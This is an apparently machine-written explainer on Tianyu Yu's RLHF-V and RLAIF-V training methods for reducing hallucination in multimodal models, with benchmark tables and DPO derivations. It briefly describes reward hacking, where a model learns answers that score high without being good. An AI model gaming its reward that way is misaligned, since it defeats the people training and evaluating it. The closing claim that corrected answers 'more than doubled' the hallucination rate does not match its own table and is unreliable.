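# Tianyu Yu's RLHF-V and RLAIF-V: reducing hallucination in multimodal models with fine-grained feedback

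## Tianyu Yu, hallucination in multimodal models, and learning from preferences

Tianyu Yu (余天予) is a machine-learning researcher at Tsinghua University in China. He works on multimodal models, which are language models that take images as well as text and answer in text. These models sometimes describe things that are not in the picture, an error called hallucination. Yu is the first author of two papers on training methods that reduce it. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) trained a model on answers in which people had corrected the wrong passages. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead used feedback from open models, whose weights anyone can download. Both methods are forms of learning from preferences, in which a model trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

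### Career and collaborators

Yu finished a degree in software engineering at Beihang University in Beijing in 2021 and began a master's in computer technology at Tsinghua the same year. His first paper, from 2020, was on phrase grounding, the task of finding the part of an image that a phrase refers to. That summer he also started a project on text under Zhiyuan Liu, according to his Chinese CV. Liu and Maosong Sun, both in Tsinghua's natural language processing group (THUNLP), co-authored most of his later work on images.

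Yu's closest collaborator is Yuan Yao, who received his doctorate from Tsinghua in 2023 and then became a postdoctoral researcher at the National University of Singapore. Tsinghua University's *Yuan Yao* page now lists him as an incoming assistant professor. Yao and Yu were co-first authors of a 2023 paper on gathering commonsense knowledge from images. For RLHF-V, they designed how to collect corrections, and Yu devised the training algorithm.

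Yu says he worked on Muffin, his first multimodal model, from February to June 2023, on RLHF-V in the second half of that year, and on RLAIF-V in the first half of 2024. He then contributed to MiniCPM-V, a family of small multimodal models, and in 2025 was first author of RLPR, a method for training reasoning.

Yu's homepage is out of date. It still lists his master's as "2021 ~ now", while the Chinese CV has it ending in June 2024. *Deep Pre-Alignment for VLMs* (2026), a conference paper by Yu, Fang and colleagues, gives his affiliation as Tsinghua but doesn't list a title or post. He also co-wrote *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026), a report by Cui, Xu and colleagues from OpenBMB, the open-source community behind the MiniCPM models. The bibliography DBLP distinguishes seven researchers called Tianyu Yu, two of them at Tsinghua, and lists the one who worked on RLHF-V as *Tianyu Yu 0002*.

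### What hallucination is, and how common

A hallucination is a statement in a model's answer that the image does not support. One test photo in the RLHF-V paper shows a small black dog on a wooden floor, watching another dog on a television. Yu and colleagues asked several models what the photo was about. InstructBLIP, an open model from 2023, described the dog and the television correctly but added three more dogs and two chairs that are not in the photo. LLaVA-RLHF, which its developers had trained specifically to reduce hallucination, added two people, two remote controls and a food or water bowl.

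Invented objects are the most common kind of hallucination. When annotators corrected a model's answers to 1,400 prompts for RLHF-V, 41.2% of their corrections concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers, 10.0% attributes such as color, and 5.3% actions; the rest were miscellaneous. A test that checks only for objects absent from the image will miss hallucinations such as putting the dog on the wrong side of the room or miscounting the televisions.

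In late 2023, every model the group tested hallucinated. Human reviewers found hallucinations in 45.9% of answers from GPT-4V, then OpenAI's best image-reading model, and in 55% to 83% of answers from the open models.

Models have improved a great deal since then, but visual perception is still a weak point. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 current models 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text. These figures measure reliability rather than hallucination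 as such, though a wrong count of mugs is also a false statement about an image. They are also a poor guide to error rates in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting prompts on which at least one of five models failed.

Two other recent tests point the same way. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), before GPT-6-Astra's results were added, eight leading models all failed on 61.8% of the counting items in each of three runs. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models as failures of perception. A fifth of all the failures came from mistaking an object, a person or a role for something else, which is close to hallucination. Another fifth came from overlooking a decisive detail, which is not close to hallucination because a model can miss something without inventing anything.

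### Where hallucinations come from

In *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models*, Guo, Lan and colleagues (2026) sort the causes of hallucination into three groups. The first is the connection between image and text, where the language component may misinterpret the visual component's output. In one of their examples, a model mistakes a red and white sign for a Chinese character. The second is faulty training data. The third is the language model itself, which may rely on its own knowledge of the world over the picture, and which picks its words partly at random.

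In the RLHF-V paper, Yu and colleagues measured how much models' knowledge of what usually appears in a scene leads them to hallucinate it. They listed the ten most common objects in each of four kinds of scene (living room, kitchen, bathroom, street), then compared how often models hallucinated those objects across all test images and in images of that scene. LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open model, hallucinated living-room objects at a rate of 25.2% across all test images and 41.8% on pictures of living rooms. GPT-4V's rate rose from 8.2% to 19.4%.

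They also blame several training practices. Captions from the web often do not match their images. Developers routinely crop training images at random to get more variety, which can remove an object that the caption still mentions. Imitating a stronger model can also increase hallucination. When the group further trained its finished RLHF-V model on 1,200 long descriptions by GPT-4V, the model mentioned far more objects, but the share of its answers with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. They attribute the rise to the model learning to write in more detail than it could recognize in the images.

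A further item on the list is instruction data written by machines, and here the group had its own earlier work to answer for.

### Muffin and UniMM-Chat

A typical multimodal model has a vision encoder that turns the image into a series of vectors, a language model, and a bridge between the two. Two kinds of bridge were common in 2023. LLaVA, the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5, used a single linear layer, which is simple but passes on more vectors as the image gets larger. InstructBLIP and others used a small extra network that compresses the image to a fixed number of vectors but requires a separate, resource-intensive round of training. In *Reformulating Vision-Language Foundation Models and Datasets Towards Universal Multimodal Assistants*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2023) proposed using neither. Their model, Muffin, uses BEiT-3, a compact network that had already learned to relate images and text.

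BEiT-3 has one channel for images and one for text, and the two exchange information in every layer. Muffin feeds the image into the first channel and a set of trainable vectors, called queries, into the second, where words would normally go. By the last layer, the queries contain a summary of the image. One further layer converts this summary into the format of the language model (Vicuna-13B), which receives it as a prefix to the user's question. The group first trained the system on 180 million image-text pairs with the language model frozen, and then trained all of it on instructions. Yu returned to a similar layout in 2026 with Deep Pre-Alignment, which replaces the vision encoder with a small but complete multimodal model. Yu and colleagues report an average gain of 1.9 points on eight benchmarks for a model with 4 billion parameters and 3.0 points for one with 32 billion.

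The instructions came largely from a new dataset, UniMM-Chat. The group built it from five existing datasets that all draw on COCO, a public collection of labeled photographs. One contains captions, one contains dialogues about the images, and three contain questions and answers, some of which require outside knowledge. Each covers only part of what a picture shows, so the group merged all the annotations of the same photograph and asked ChatGPT to write a ten-round conversation about it. This produced 117,238 dialogues and about 1.1 million instructions. ChatGPT saw only the annotations, not the photographs, and was told to write as if it were looking at the image and to add no unsupported details.

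On UniMM-Bench, the group's own set of 400 questions, with answers graded by GPT-4, Muffin scored 73.4, against 68.8 for InstructBLIP and 67.2 for LLaVA. On LLaVA's own 90-question test, Muffin only narrowly beat LLaVA, 85.7 to 84.9. Most of the gain came from the data. Without UniMM-Chat, Muffin scored 68.6 on UniMM-Bench, about level with InstructBLIP. Merging the annotations also helped. In a separate comparison on LLaVA's test, dialogues that ChatGPT wrote from the merged annotations gave a score of 78.6, against 65.6 for dialogues it wrote from one dataset at a time. The UniMM-Bench scores should be read with some caution because three of the benchmark's four sources also supplied questions for UniMM-Chat, though Yu and colleagues removed the overlapping images.

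None of these scores counted hallucinations. When the group counted them a few months later for the RLHF-V paper, Muffin, which had the better question-answering scores, had at least one in 74.7% of its answers, compared with 63.7% for InstructBLIP. In the same paper, Yu and colleagues attribute some hallucination to instruction datasets that ChatGPT or GPT-4 wrote from text annotations, including Muffin's. Their evidence is indirect. Further training on VQAv2, a dataset of questions with human answers, lowered Muffin's rate to 65.1%. But VQAv2 answers are only a few words long, so the model may have just learned to say less, and the share of answers with an invented object did not fall.

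### RLHF, RLAIF and DPO

Whoever writes the instructions, instruction tuning shows a model only good answers to imitate, and better data does not remove this limit. Yu and colleagues argue that this is why hallucination persists. A model that has seen no bad answers has little chance to learn to tell a reasonable inference from an invention.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies the counterexamples. People compare several answers to the same prompt and mark which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any answer. The language model then generates answers, receives scores, and is adjusted to produce answers that score well. A penalty keeps it close to the reference model, a frozen copy of itself from before this training, because the reward model only approximates human judgment. Without the penalty, the language model will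 find answers that score high without being good (reward hacking).

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same procedure, but a model makes the comparisons. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in 2022 in *Constitutional AI*. AI judgments are cheap, and developers can collect as many as they want. But any error the judging model misses enters the training data as if it were correct, which is a worry when the judge is itself a multimodal model that hallucinates.

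RLHF in this form is laborious, since it keeps several large models running at once. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut in 2023, direct preference optimization (DPO), and both of Yu's methods build on it. Their starting point is that the model which best solves the RLHF problem, reward and penalty together, has a fixed mathematical relation to the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\bigl(s(x,y) + \log Z(x)\bigr), \qquad s(x,y) = \log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

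Here $x$ is the input (image and prompt) and $y$ is an answer. $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives this answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the probability that the reference model gives it. The difference of their logarithms, $s(x,y)$, is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is a normalizing term that depends only on the input. An answer's reward thus measures how much more likely it has become since training began, so a separate reward model is unnecessary.

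A preference pair consists of a better answer $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$ to the same input. In the difference between their rewards $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is the DPO loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l))\bigr)\Bigr]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all preference pairs. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which we can read as the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$. At the start the two models are identical, so both values of $s$ are zero and $\sigma$ gives one half. Suppose training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value used in RLHF-V, $\sigma$ then rises to two thirds and the loss for this pair drops from 0.69 to 0.41.

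Two properties of the formula matter for hallucination. First, the loss depends only on the gap between the answers, so it can shrink even while the better answer becomes less likely, provided the worse one's probability falls further. Second, the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), all of which count equally. If a long description includes one invented chair, the loss gives the chair no extra weight. RLHF-V changes the second property by using a variant that gives corrected passages more weight.

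### Four ways of counting hallucinations

Claims about either method are based mainly on four benchmarks, which differ in the task given to the model and in who judges whether its answer is true.

| Benchmark | Material | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench | Detailed descriptions of 300 COCO photographs | ChatGPT extracts the objects, a program compares them with COCO's labels | Response-level and mention-level rates |
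| MMHal-Bench | 96 photographs with one question each | GPT-4, with a human answer and object labels to compare | Informativeness score and response-level rate |
| MHumanEval | 146 samples: 50 from Object HalBench, 96 from MMHal-Bench | Human annotators | Response-level rate, overall and by type |
| AMBER | About 1,000 images, with descriptions and yes/no questions | A program, using human labels | Hallucination rates for descriptions, accuracy for yes/no questions |

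The response-level rate is the share of answers with at least one hallucination, and the mention-level rate is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image. The response-level rate penalizes long answers, because each added sentence is another chance to hallucinate. GPT-4V mentions about twice as many objects per answer as the RLHF-V model, so equal response-level rates would not mean the two models are equally accurate. A model can also lower both rates by describing only what is obvious.

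Object HalBench takes few resources to run and tests long descriptions, where hallucination is worst. But it covers only the object categories that COCO's annotators labeled. It misses wrong colors, positions and counts, and object errors made up less than half of all the errors that RLHF-V's annotators counted.

MMHal-Bench tests for more than object hallucinations, though most of its questions need a short answer. Its weak point is its judge, GPT-4, which works from labels that do not cover everything in the image. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations from these labels, so they kept its informativeness score but had people check for hallucinations.

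They created MHumanEval to fill these gaps. Annotators mark each hallucinated passage and its type, which makes it the most trustworthy of the four for judging a single answer and the only one that shows position and number errors separately in long descriptions. But it has only 146 samples, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, and a difference of two or three points between models means little. Every new model also needs a new round of human labeling, and different annotators may disagree about what counts as a hallucination.

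AMBER, which Junyang Wang and colleagues published in 2023, needs no language model as a judge and covers attributes and relations as well as objects. Most of it consists of yes/no questions, such as whether there is a dog in the picture. Yu and colleagues had avoided such tests for RLHF-V because they are a poor measure of long, open answers. For example, a model may correctly answer that there is no second dog in the room but still mention one when it describes the scene.

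## RLHF-V: learning from human corrections of wrong passages

In standard RLHF, people rank whole answers, which can be hard when the answers are long descriptions of an image. One photo in the RLHF-V paper shows flags and a clock tower whose clock reads 15:26. One model answer gives the time as 11:50 and calls the flags orange and pink. Another gives it as about 11:20, puts the flags in the wrong corner and adds people scattered through the scene. According to Yu and colleagues, annotators usually cannot agree on which of two such answers is better. Even when they agree, the model doesn't learn the correct time from their ranking.

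### What a ranking mixes together

The paper treats the difference $Y$ between a preferred answer and a worse one as a sum:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is what people actually prefer, such as the correct time. $Y_s$ is shallow bias, meaning features that happen to be more common in the preferred answers but are not why people chose them, such as frequent use of certain words. Learning these features leads to reward hacking. $Y_n$ is noise from wording, since there are many ways to say the same thing. This noise does not bias the model, but the model needs more examples to learn the preference despite it. Yu and colleagues use the formula to organize their argument and do not estimate the size of each part.

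Shallow bias did affect LLaVA-RLHF, the first multimodal model trained with RLHF. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), Sun, Shen and colleagues paid crowdworkers $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons, asking them to pick the answer with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if neither had any. Standard RLHF on these choices taught the model to write longer answers rather than more accurate ones. Its LLaVA-Bench score for general quality rose from 86.3 to 93.4, but its MMHal-Bench score stayed at 1.8. Sun and colleagues then gave the reward model human-written captions as a reference and penalized long answers, and the MMHal-Bench score rose to 2.1.

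### Correcting instead of ranking

RLHF-V's annotators rewrote the wrong passages of an answer and left the rest alone. The original and corrected versions form a preference pair. Because the two share most of their wording, much of the bias and noise cancels out. The corrected version also contains the right answer. Yu and colleagues say that corrections exclude shallow bias altogether, but that may be too strong. If annotators delete an invented object more often than they replace it with a real one, the corrected answers will be shorter on average, and the model can learn to write less.

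The group took 1,400 prompts from UniMM-Chat and from a list of image-description requests that GPT-4 had written, and had Muffin answer them. After annotation, the answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. The project's web page, *Towards Trustworthy MLLMs via Behavior Alignment from Fine-grained Correctional Human Feedback* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), lists about 3,700 corrections. The project has since released a larger set of 5,700 items, according to SourcePulse's *RLHF-V by RLHF-V*, a summary of its code repository.

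Yu devised the training algorithm, wrote the training code, and worked with Yao, Haoye Zhang and others to supervise the annotators and build the evaluation. The people who designed the method therefore also built MHumanEval, the broadest test of it.

### Dense direct preference optimization

Dense direct preference optimization (DDPO) keeps the DPO loss but replaces the unweighted sum of the tokens' log-probabilities with a weighted average:

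$$\log \pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{N}\Bigl[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i|x,y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i|x,y_{<i})\Bigr], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma\,|y_c|$$

$p(y_i|x,y_{<i})$ is the probability of token $y_i$ given the input and all the tokens before it. $y_u$ is the set of tokens in unchanged segments, $y_c$ is the set in corrected segments, and $|y_u|$ and $|y_c|$ are the numbers of tokens in each. The weight $\gamma$ is 5 in RLHF-V. If an answer has 60 tokens and 6 of them are in corrected segments, those 6 make up 10% of the total weight in plain DPO. In DDPO, $N$ is 54 + 5 × 6 = 84, and their share rises to 30/84, or about 36%.

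The normalizer $N$ is meant to stop longer answers from getting higher scores, but it also makes the penalty for moving away from the reference model much weaker. Suppose training doubles the probability of each of the 6 corrected tokens in the better answer and changes nothing else. In plain DPO, the answer's score $s$ rises by 4.2, and with $\beta = 0.5$, $\sigma$ goes from 0.5 to 0.89, so the loss has little further to fall. In DDPO, $s$ rises by only 0.25 and $\sigma$ reaches 0.53, so moving further from the reference model can still reduce the loss a lot. With $\gamma = 1$ and two answers of equal length, DDPO would be the same as plain DPO with $\beta$ divided by that length.

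The group also made two changes to address the faulty training practices it had identified. It fine-tuned the model on VQAv2, whose human-written answers were meant to counteract the errors in machine-written instructions, and it stopped cropping training images at random. DDPO training then made seven passes over the corrections and took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs.

### Results

The table gives hallucination rates in percent.

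| Model | Object HalBench, response-level | Object HalBench, mention-level | MHumanEval, objects | MHumanEval, all types | MMHal-Bench, response-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 50.5 | 24.5 | 33.6 | 74.7 | 68.8 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 38.1 | 18.9 | 37.7 | 72.6 | 65.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46.3 | 22.6 | 30.8 | 61.0 | 52.1 |
| RLHF-V | 12.2 | 7.5 | 21.9 | 55.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4V | 13.6 | 7.3 | 22.6 | 45.9 | 31.3 |

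RLHF-V hallucinates less than Muffin. On Object HalBench, its response-level hallucination rate is 12.2%, down from Muffin's 50.5%. On MHumanEval, 81 of its 146 answers contain a hallucination of some kind, compared with 109 of Muffin's and 67 of GPT-4V's.

RLHF-V reduces the base model's hallucination rate by 34.8%, according to the paper's abstract. This figure is the relative drop in object hallucinations on MHumanEval, from 33.6% to 21.9%. For hallucinations of all types, the relative drop is 26%.

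RLHF-V has a large lead over other open models on Object HalBench. On MHumanEval, it is only eight answers ahead of LLaVA-1.5, which is within the margin of error, and on MMHal-Bench the two are level.

Yu and colleagues also tested RLHF-V on familiar scenes. Averaged over the four kinds of scene, its hallucination rate for typical objects was 1.7 points higher in the matching scene than across all images, compared with 5.0 points for GPT-4V and 9.2 for LLaVA-1.5. They conclude that RLHF-V is more robust than GPT-4V against this kind of over-generalization. But RLHF-V started from a much lower rate than LLaVA-1.5, and the two models' rates rose by about the same proportion, 43% for RLHF-V (from 3.9% to 5.6%) and 42% for LLaVA-1.5 (from 21.8% to 31.0%). GPT-4V's rate rose by 88% (from 5.7% to 10.8%).

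### What each part contributed

To see which parts of the method mattered, the group trained versions with one part changed and tested them on MHumanEval:

| Version | Objects | Positions | Numbers | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| VQAv2 tuning, no corrections | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| RLHF-V with plain DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
| RLHF-V with image cropping | 18.5 | 13.7 | 14.4 | 59.6 |
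| RLHF-V | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |

Half of the drop in the all-types rate, 9.6 of 19.2 points, came from tuning on VQAv2, before the model was trained on any corrections. That tuning mostly reduced wrong numbers. Errors about objects and positions decreased only with training on the corrections.

The evidence for DDPO itself is weak. Plain DPO on the same corrections reaches 57.5%, a difference of three answers out of 146. The two methods tie on objects, while DDPO has six fewer answers with a wrong position but four more with a wrong number. The test also does not separate the effect of the extra weight on corrected segments from that of the normalizer, so either could explain a real advantage.

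A plausible reason the weighting adds so little is that plain DPO already learns mainly from the corrected passages. The two answers in a pair are identical up to the first correction, so in plain DPO everything before that point cancels out of the gap between their scores. After it, the unchanged words follow slightly different text, but their contributions should still largely cancel. The 36% in the example above is a share of one answer's score, and the corrected tokens' share of the gap between the two answers is probably much larger under either method.

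Restoring cropping raised the all-types rate to 59.6% but lowered the rate for objects, even though invented objects are the error that cropping should cause. Each difference is only five or six answers. The result is clearer on VQAv2, which has about 107,000 test questions and where accuracy fell from 80.0 to 77.1 with cropping.

### Does RLHF-V just say less?

GPT-4V and RLHF-V are about equally accurate per object mentioned, with mention-level hallucination rates of 7.3% and 7.5%, but GPT-4V mentions 2.1 times as many objects per answer. For one photo of a kitchen, RLHF-V wrote three sentences about the walls, cabinets, island, stove and sink. GPT-4V wrote a page that covered the floor tiles, the lighting and a green trash bin, but invented a range hood and a bottle.

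GPT-4V's errors are also more concentrated. Among its answers that contain hallucinations, the worst 45.6% account for three quarters of all its errors, compared with the worst 64.6% for RLHF-V. This helps explain why GPT-4V has fewer answers with any hallucination, even though it matches RLHF-V on objects and does worse on positions.

It is harder to tell whether RLHF-V also says less than Muffin, because the paper gives no object count for Muffin. Shorter answers alone would not lower the mention-level rate, which fell from 24.5% to 7.5%, but leaving out the objects that are hardest to recognize would. The helpfulness scores are mixed. On LLaVA-Bench, RLHF-V scored 3.8 points higher than Muffin in conversation, but 4.4 lower in detailed description and 6.1 lower in complex reasoning, with only 30 questions in each category. Yu and colleagues call these results comparable to the base model's.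 On MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 rated RLHF-V's answers as more informative than Muffin's (40.0 against 33.4), but Sun and colleagues, who created the benchmark, warn that short or evasive answers can score well on it.

### Are corrections better than rankings?

Yu and colleagues tested this by training on different amounts of their own data and on 2,200 comparisons about hallucination from LLaVA-RLHF. The model trained on 200 corrections hallucinated about as often as the one trained on the 2,200 comparisons. They attribute this to the format, because corrections leave less room for disagreement and show directly where the error is.

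But the two datasets also differ in their prompts and in which model generated the answers. Muffin generated the answers for RLHF-V, and the model being trained was a version of Muffin, so the corrections addressed mistakes it makes. The answers in the LLaVA-RLHF data came from a model based on LLaVA. In a fair comparison, annotators would rank and correct the same model's answers to the same prompts.

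There is some evidence that it matters which model wrote the corrected responses. When the group applied its data and method to LLaVA, LLaVA's hallucination rate fell by only a relative 5.9%, and its number of hallucinations by 13.8%. For the Muffin-based model, the corrections lowered the rate by 15% from its level after VQAv2 tuning. LLaVA differs from Muffin in other ways, so this is only a hint. The group also used the method on OmniLMM-12B, a stronger model, and retested the corrections for RLAIF-V.

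Better evidence that locating errors helps comes from work on text. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write less toxic text. The reward came from a toxicity detector that scored either the whole text at once or each sentence as the model wrote it. The average toxicity score fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with whole-text rewards and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Since both versions used the same detector, the difference comes from the finer feedback and not from better data.

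In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues had people mark irrelevant passages, false statements and missing information in long answers to questions. Marking one answer took about six minutes, as long as comparing four answers in pairs. Annotators agreed with each other more when marking errors than when comparing answers, though they rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. A reward model trained on the comparisons predicted people's choices only 57.2% of the time. In overall quality, people preferred the model trained on marked errors to one trained on comparisons in 30.5% of cases, preferred the other in 24.5%, and judged the rest ties. The advantage was modest, but the comparison-trained model had learned directly from the kind of overall preference being tested.

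### Marking errors without correcting them

The closest earlier method for images also marks errors but does not correct them. In *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023) had annotators label passages in 16,000 image descriptions by InstructBLIP as accurate, inaccurate or analysis (subjective comments, such as remarks on the mood of a scene). Their variant of DPO treats each passage separately, so it needs no pairs. Training makes accurate passages more likely with the loss $-\log\sigma(\beta s)$ and inaccurate ones less likely with the loss $-\log\sigma(-\beta s)$, where $s$ is the change in the passage's log-probability since training began.

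In a human evaluation on 50 images, the share of inaccurate words, excluding analysis, fell from 29% to 17%, a relative drop of 41%. RLHF-V's 34.8% counts answers rather than words, so the two figures are not comparable. Gunjal and colleagues also trained a reward model on the labels and used it for best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With 64 answers per question, the share of inaccurate words was 13%, but generating that many is too slow for most uses.

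Yu and colleagues object that such labels are incomplete, since a model can learn from them that 11:50 is wrong but not that the clock reads 15:26. Training that discourages a passage without offering a replacement can also fail to improve accuracy. When Gunjal and colleagues treated analysis as an error too, the improvement disappeared, and 30% of the words were inaccurate. They suspect this is because InstructBLIP often ends a description with a general comment, and with that comment less likely, the model kept writing after it had run out of accurate things to say. They also noticed that training had made descriptions slightly more generic, so the worry about saying less applies to their method as well. No experiment in these papers compares marks with corrections of the same answers, so the advantage of corrections has not been shown experimentally.

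### Later methods

Later work has kept the focus on short passages but replaced the human annotators. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models via Fine-Grained AI Feedback*, used proprietary models to label a small set of sentences and trained a detector on the labels. Their system finds hallucinated sentences and rewrites them, which produces preference pairs much like RLHF-V's but without human corrections. Their version of DPO also weights hallucinations by severity, whereas DDPO gives every corrected token the same weight.

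Two methods in the survey by Guo and colleagues change what the model learns from. SENTINEL, by Peng and colleagues, tries to stop the first hallucination in an answer, because one hallucination leads to others later on. It builds preference pairs from single sentences, using object detectors to cross-check each other's results. EFUF, by Xing and colleagues, uses no preference pairs. It sorts passages by how well they match the image according to CLIP, a model that scores the similarity of images and text, and then trains the multimodal model to make the poorly matching ones less likely. Other terms in its loss preserve accurate passages and keep the text fluent.

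At the end of the RLHF-V paper, Yu and colleagues wrote that they would explore a similar change, collecting preferences from multimodal models once these were more trustworthy and capable.

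## RLAIF-V: learning from the judgments of open models

In RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues carried out this plan using only open models. These models judge long answers unreliably, so the group asked the labeler model, which does the judging, many small questions instead of one large one.

### From one answer to a preference pair

For the earlier photo of the flags and the clock tower, the model in training answers the same prompt several times under identical conditions, so the answers differ only because words are chosen at random. One answer might put the time at about 11:20 and add people scattered through the scene, while another gets the time right.

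A small language model, Llama 3 8B, splits each answer into atomic claims, leaving out opinions. It then turns each claim into a yes/no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?" The labeler model answers each question separately, with the image as input. If it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", the claim counts as rejected. An answer's score is minus the number of rejected claims, so an answer with one rejected claim scores higher than an answer with three.

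Answers with different scores form preference pairs. A length filter is meant to stop the preferred answers from simply being the shorter ones. The model trains on the pairs with plain DPO. The cycle then repeats with new answers from the improved model, because the old pairs no longer reflect its mistakes. The process runs for four rounds with 4,000 instructions each. For a model with 7 billion parameters, collecting the feedback took 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and training took six hours.

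Sampling both answers from one model is a way to remove the shallow bias and noise terms in the group's earlier formula. Both answers have the same house style, so they should differ mostly in their errors.

### Earlier uses of AI feedback

In Constitutional AI, a model compares answers using written principles. Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google found in 2023 that AI preferences worked about as well as human ones for training a model to summarize text. In both cases the judge only has to read, but judging a description of an image also requires seeing the image correctly. Earlier multimodal work relied on proprietary models for that. The developers of Silkie built a dataset called VLFeedback by having GPT-4V rate answers. Xiao and colleagues used GPT-4 and GPT-4V to label 6,000 image descriptions for their method, HSA-DPO.

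RLAIF-V does not need a proprietary model, and its prompts include questions and text-reading tasks as well as descriptions. When Yu and colleagues trained on equal amounts of data from each source, their own feedback gave better results than VLFeedback.

### Results

The group tested two settings. In one, LLaVA 1.5 7B learned from the judgments of a larger model, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, and in the other, OmniLMM 12B learned from its own. The rates are percentages measured without best-of-N.

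| Model | Labeler model | Object HalBench, response-level | MHumanEval, all types |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | none | 54.5 | 67.1 |
| RLAIF-V 7B | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 10.5 | 44.5 |
| OmniLMM 12B | none | 19.4 | 52.7 |
| RLAIF-V 12B | OmniLMM 12B | 4.5 | 35.6 |
| GPT-4V | none | 13.6 | 45.9 |

Like RLHF-V, RLAIF-V reduces invented objects much more than errors in general. The 7B model's hallucination rate fell by a relative 80.7% on Object HalBench but by 33.7% on MHumanEval, where 65 of its 146 answers still contain a hallucination.

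The 12B result is more surprising, since the judge was no more capable than the model it was judging. This can work because checking one claim is easier than writing a whole description. A model that describes a chair that isn't in the image may still answer "no" when asked whether there is a chair. But if it misreads the clock in every answer and again when questioned, the method will not find the error.

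### Choosing among answers with the trained model

The trained model can also serve as a judge at inference time. For best-of-N sampling, the group scored each answer by $s(x,y)/|y|$, which is $s$ from the DPO formula divided by the number of tokens in the answer. Without the division, the selection favors short answers. When the group used the 12B model's reward to choose among 64 answers by LLaVA 1.5 7B, the chosen answers were on average 7.7 words shorter than ordinary ones if the reward was not divided by length, and 3.9 words longer if it was.

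The group measured the gains on RefoMB, a benchmark it built for this paper. RefoMB has 120 images with three instructions each, which cover perception, reasoning, text reading and creative writing. GPT-4 judges a model's answer against GPT-4V's, using a description of the image that averages 706 words. GPT-4V drafted these descriptions, and people corrected and extended them. Human reviewers agreed with 96 of 100 RefoMB verdicts, compared with 85 of 100 for MMHal-Bench. In the table, a score of 50% means a tie with GPT-4V. The trustworthiness score is based on which answer has fewer hallucinations, and the overall score also considers helpfulness.

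| Model | Trustworthiness, 99 instructions | Overall, 99 instructions | Trustworthiness, 261 instructions | Overall, 261 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V 7B | 47.2 | 22.5 | 44.4 | 18.2 |
| RLAIF-V 7B, best of 32 | 55.7 | 24.4 | 48.7 | 18.8 |
| RLAIF-V 12B | 58.1 | 28.3 | 54.8 | 25.9 |
| RLAIF-V 12B, best of 16 | 62.9 | 30.3 | 56.9 | 25.2 |

Best-of-N improved trustworthiness by two to nine points, but overall quality by at most two. On the larger set, the 12B model's overall score fell slightly. These gains are small for a method that generates 16 or 32 answers to every question.

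### Judging claims or whole answers

The group compared claim-by-claim judging with prompting the labeler model to rate whole answers for accuracy and helpfulness. Human evaluators agreed with 96.7% of the pairs from claim-by-claim judging and 66.7% of those from whole-answer ratings. They were counted as agreeing if they found the preferred answer at least as good as the other, so ties raised both percentages. These percentages match 29 and 20 pairs out of 30. If the sample was that small, they are imprecise, but a gap this large is still unlikely to be due to chance.

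### Human corrections revisited

RLAIF-V also gave the group a way to compare its human data with AI feedback. It trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on three kinds of pairs, all based on prompts from the RLHF-V dataset:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Object HalBench, response-level |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's answer, corrected by people | The same answer before correction | 28.5 |
| Another model's answer, corrected by people | LLaVA 1.5's own | 25.7 |
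| LLaVA 1.5's own | LLaVA 1.5's own | 10.1 |

Human corrections roughly halved the original hallucination rate of 54.5%, but the model's own answers, sorted by an open model, lowered it much further. As the middle row shows, using the corrected answers as the preferred ones more than doubled the hallucination rate, even though they were more accurate than anything LLaVA 1.5 had written.

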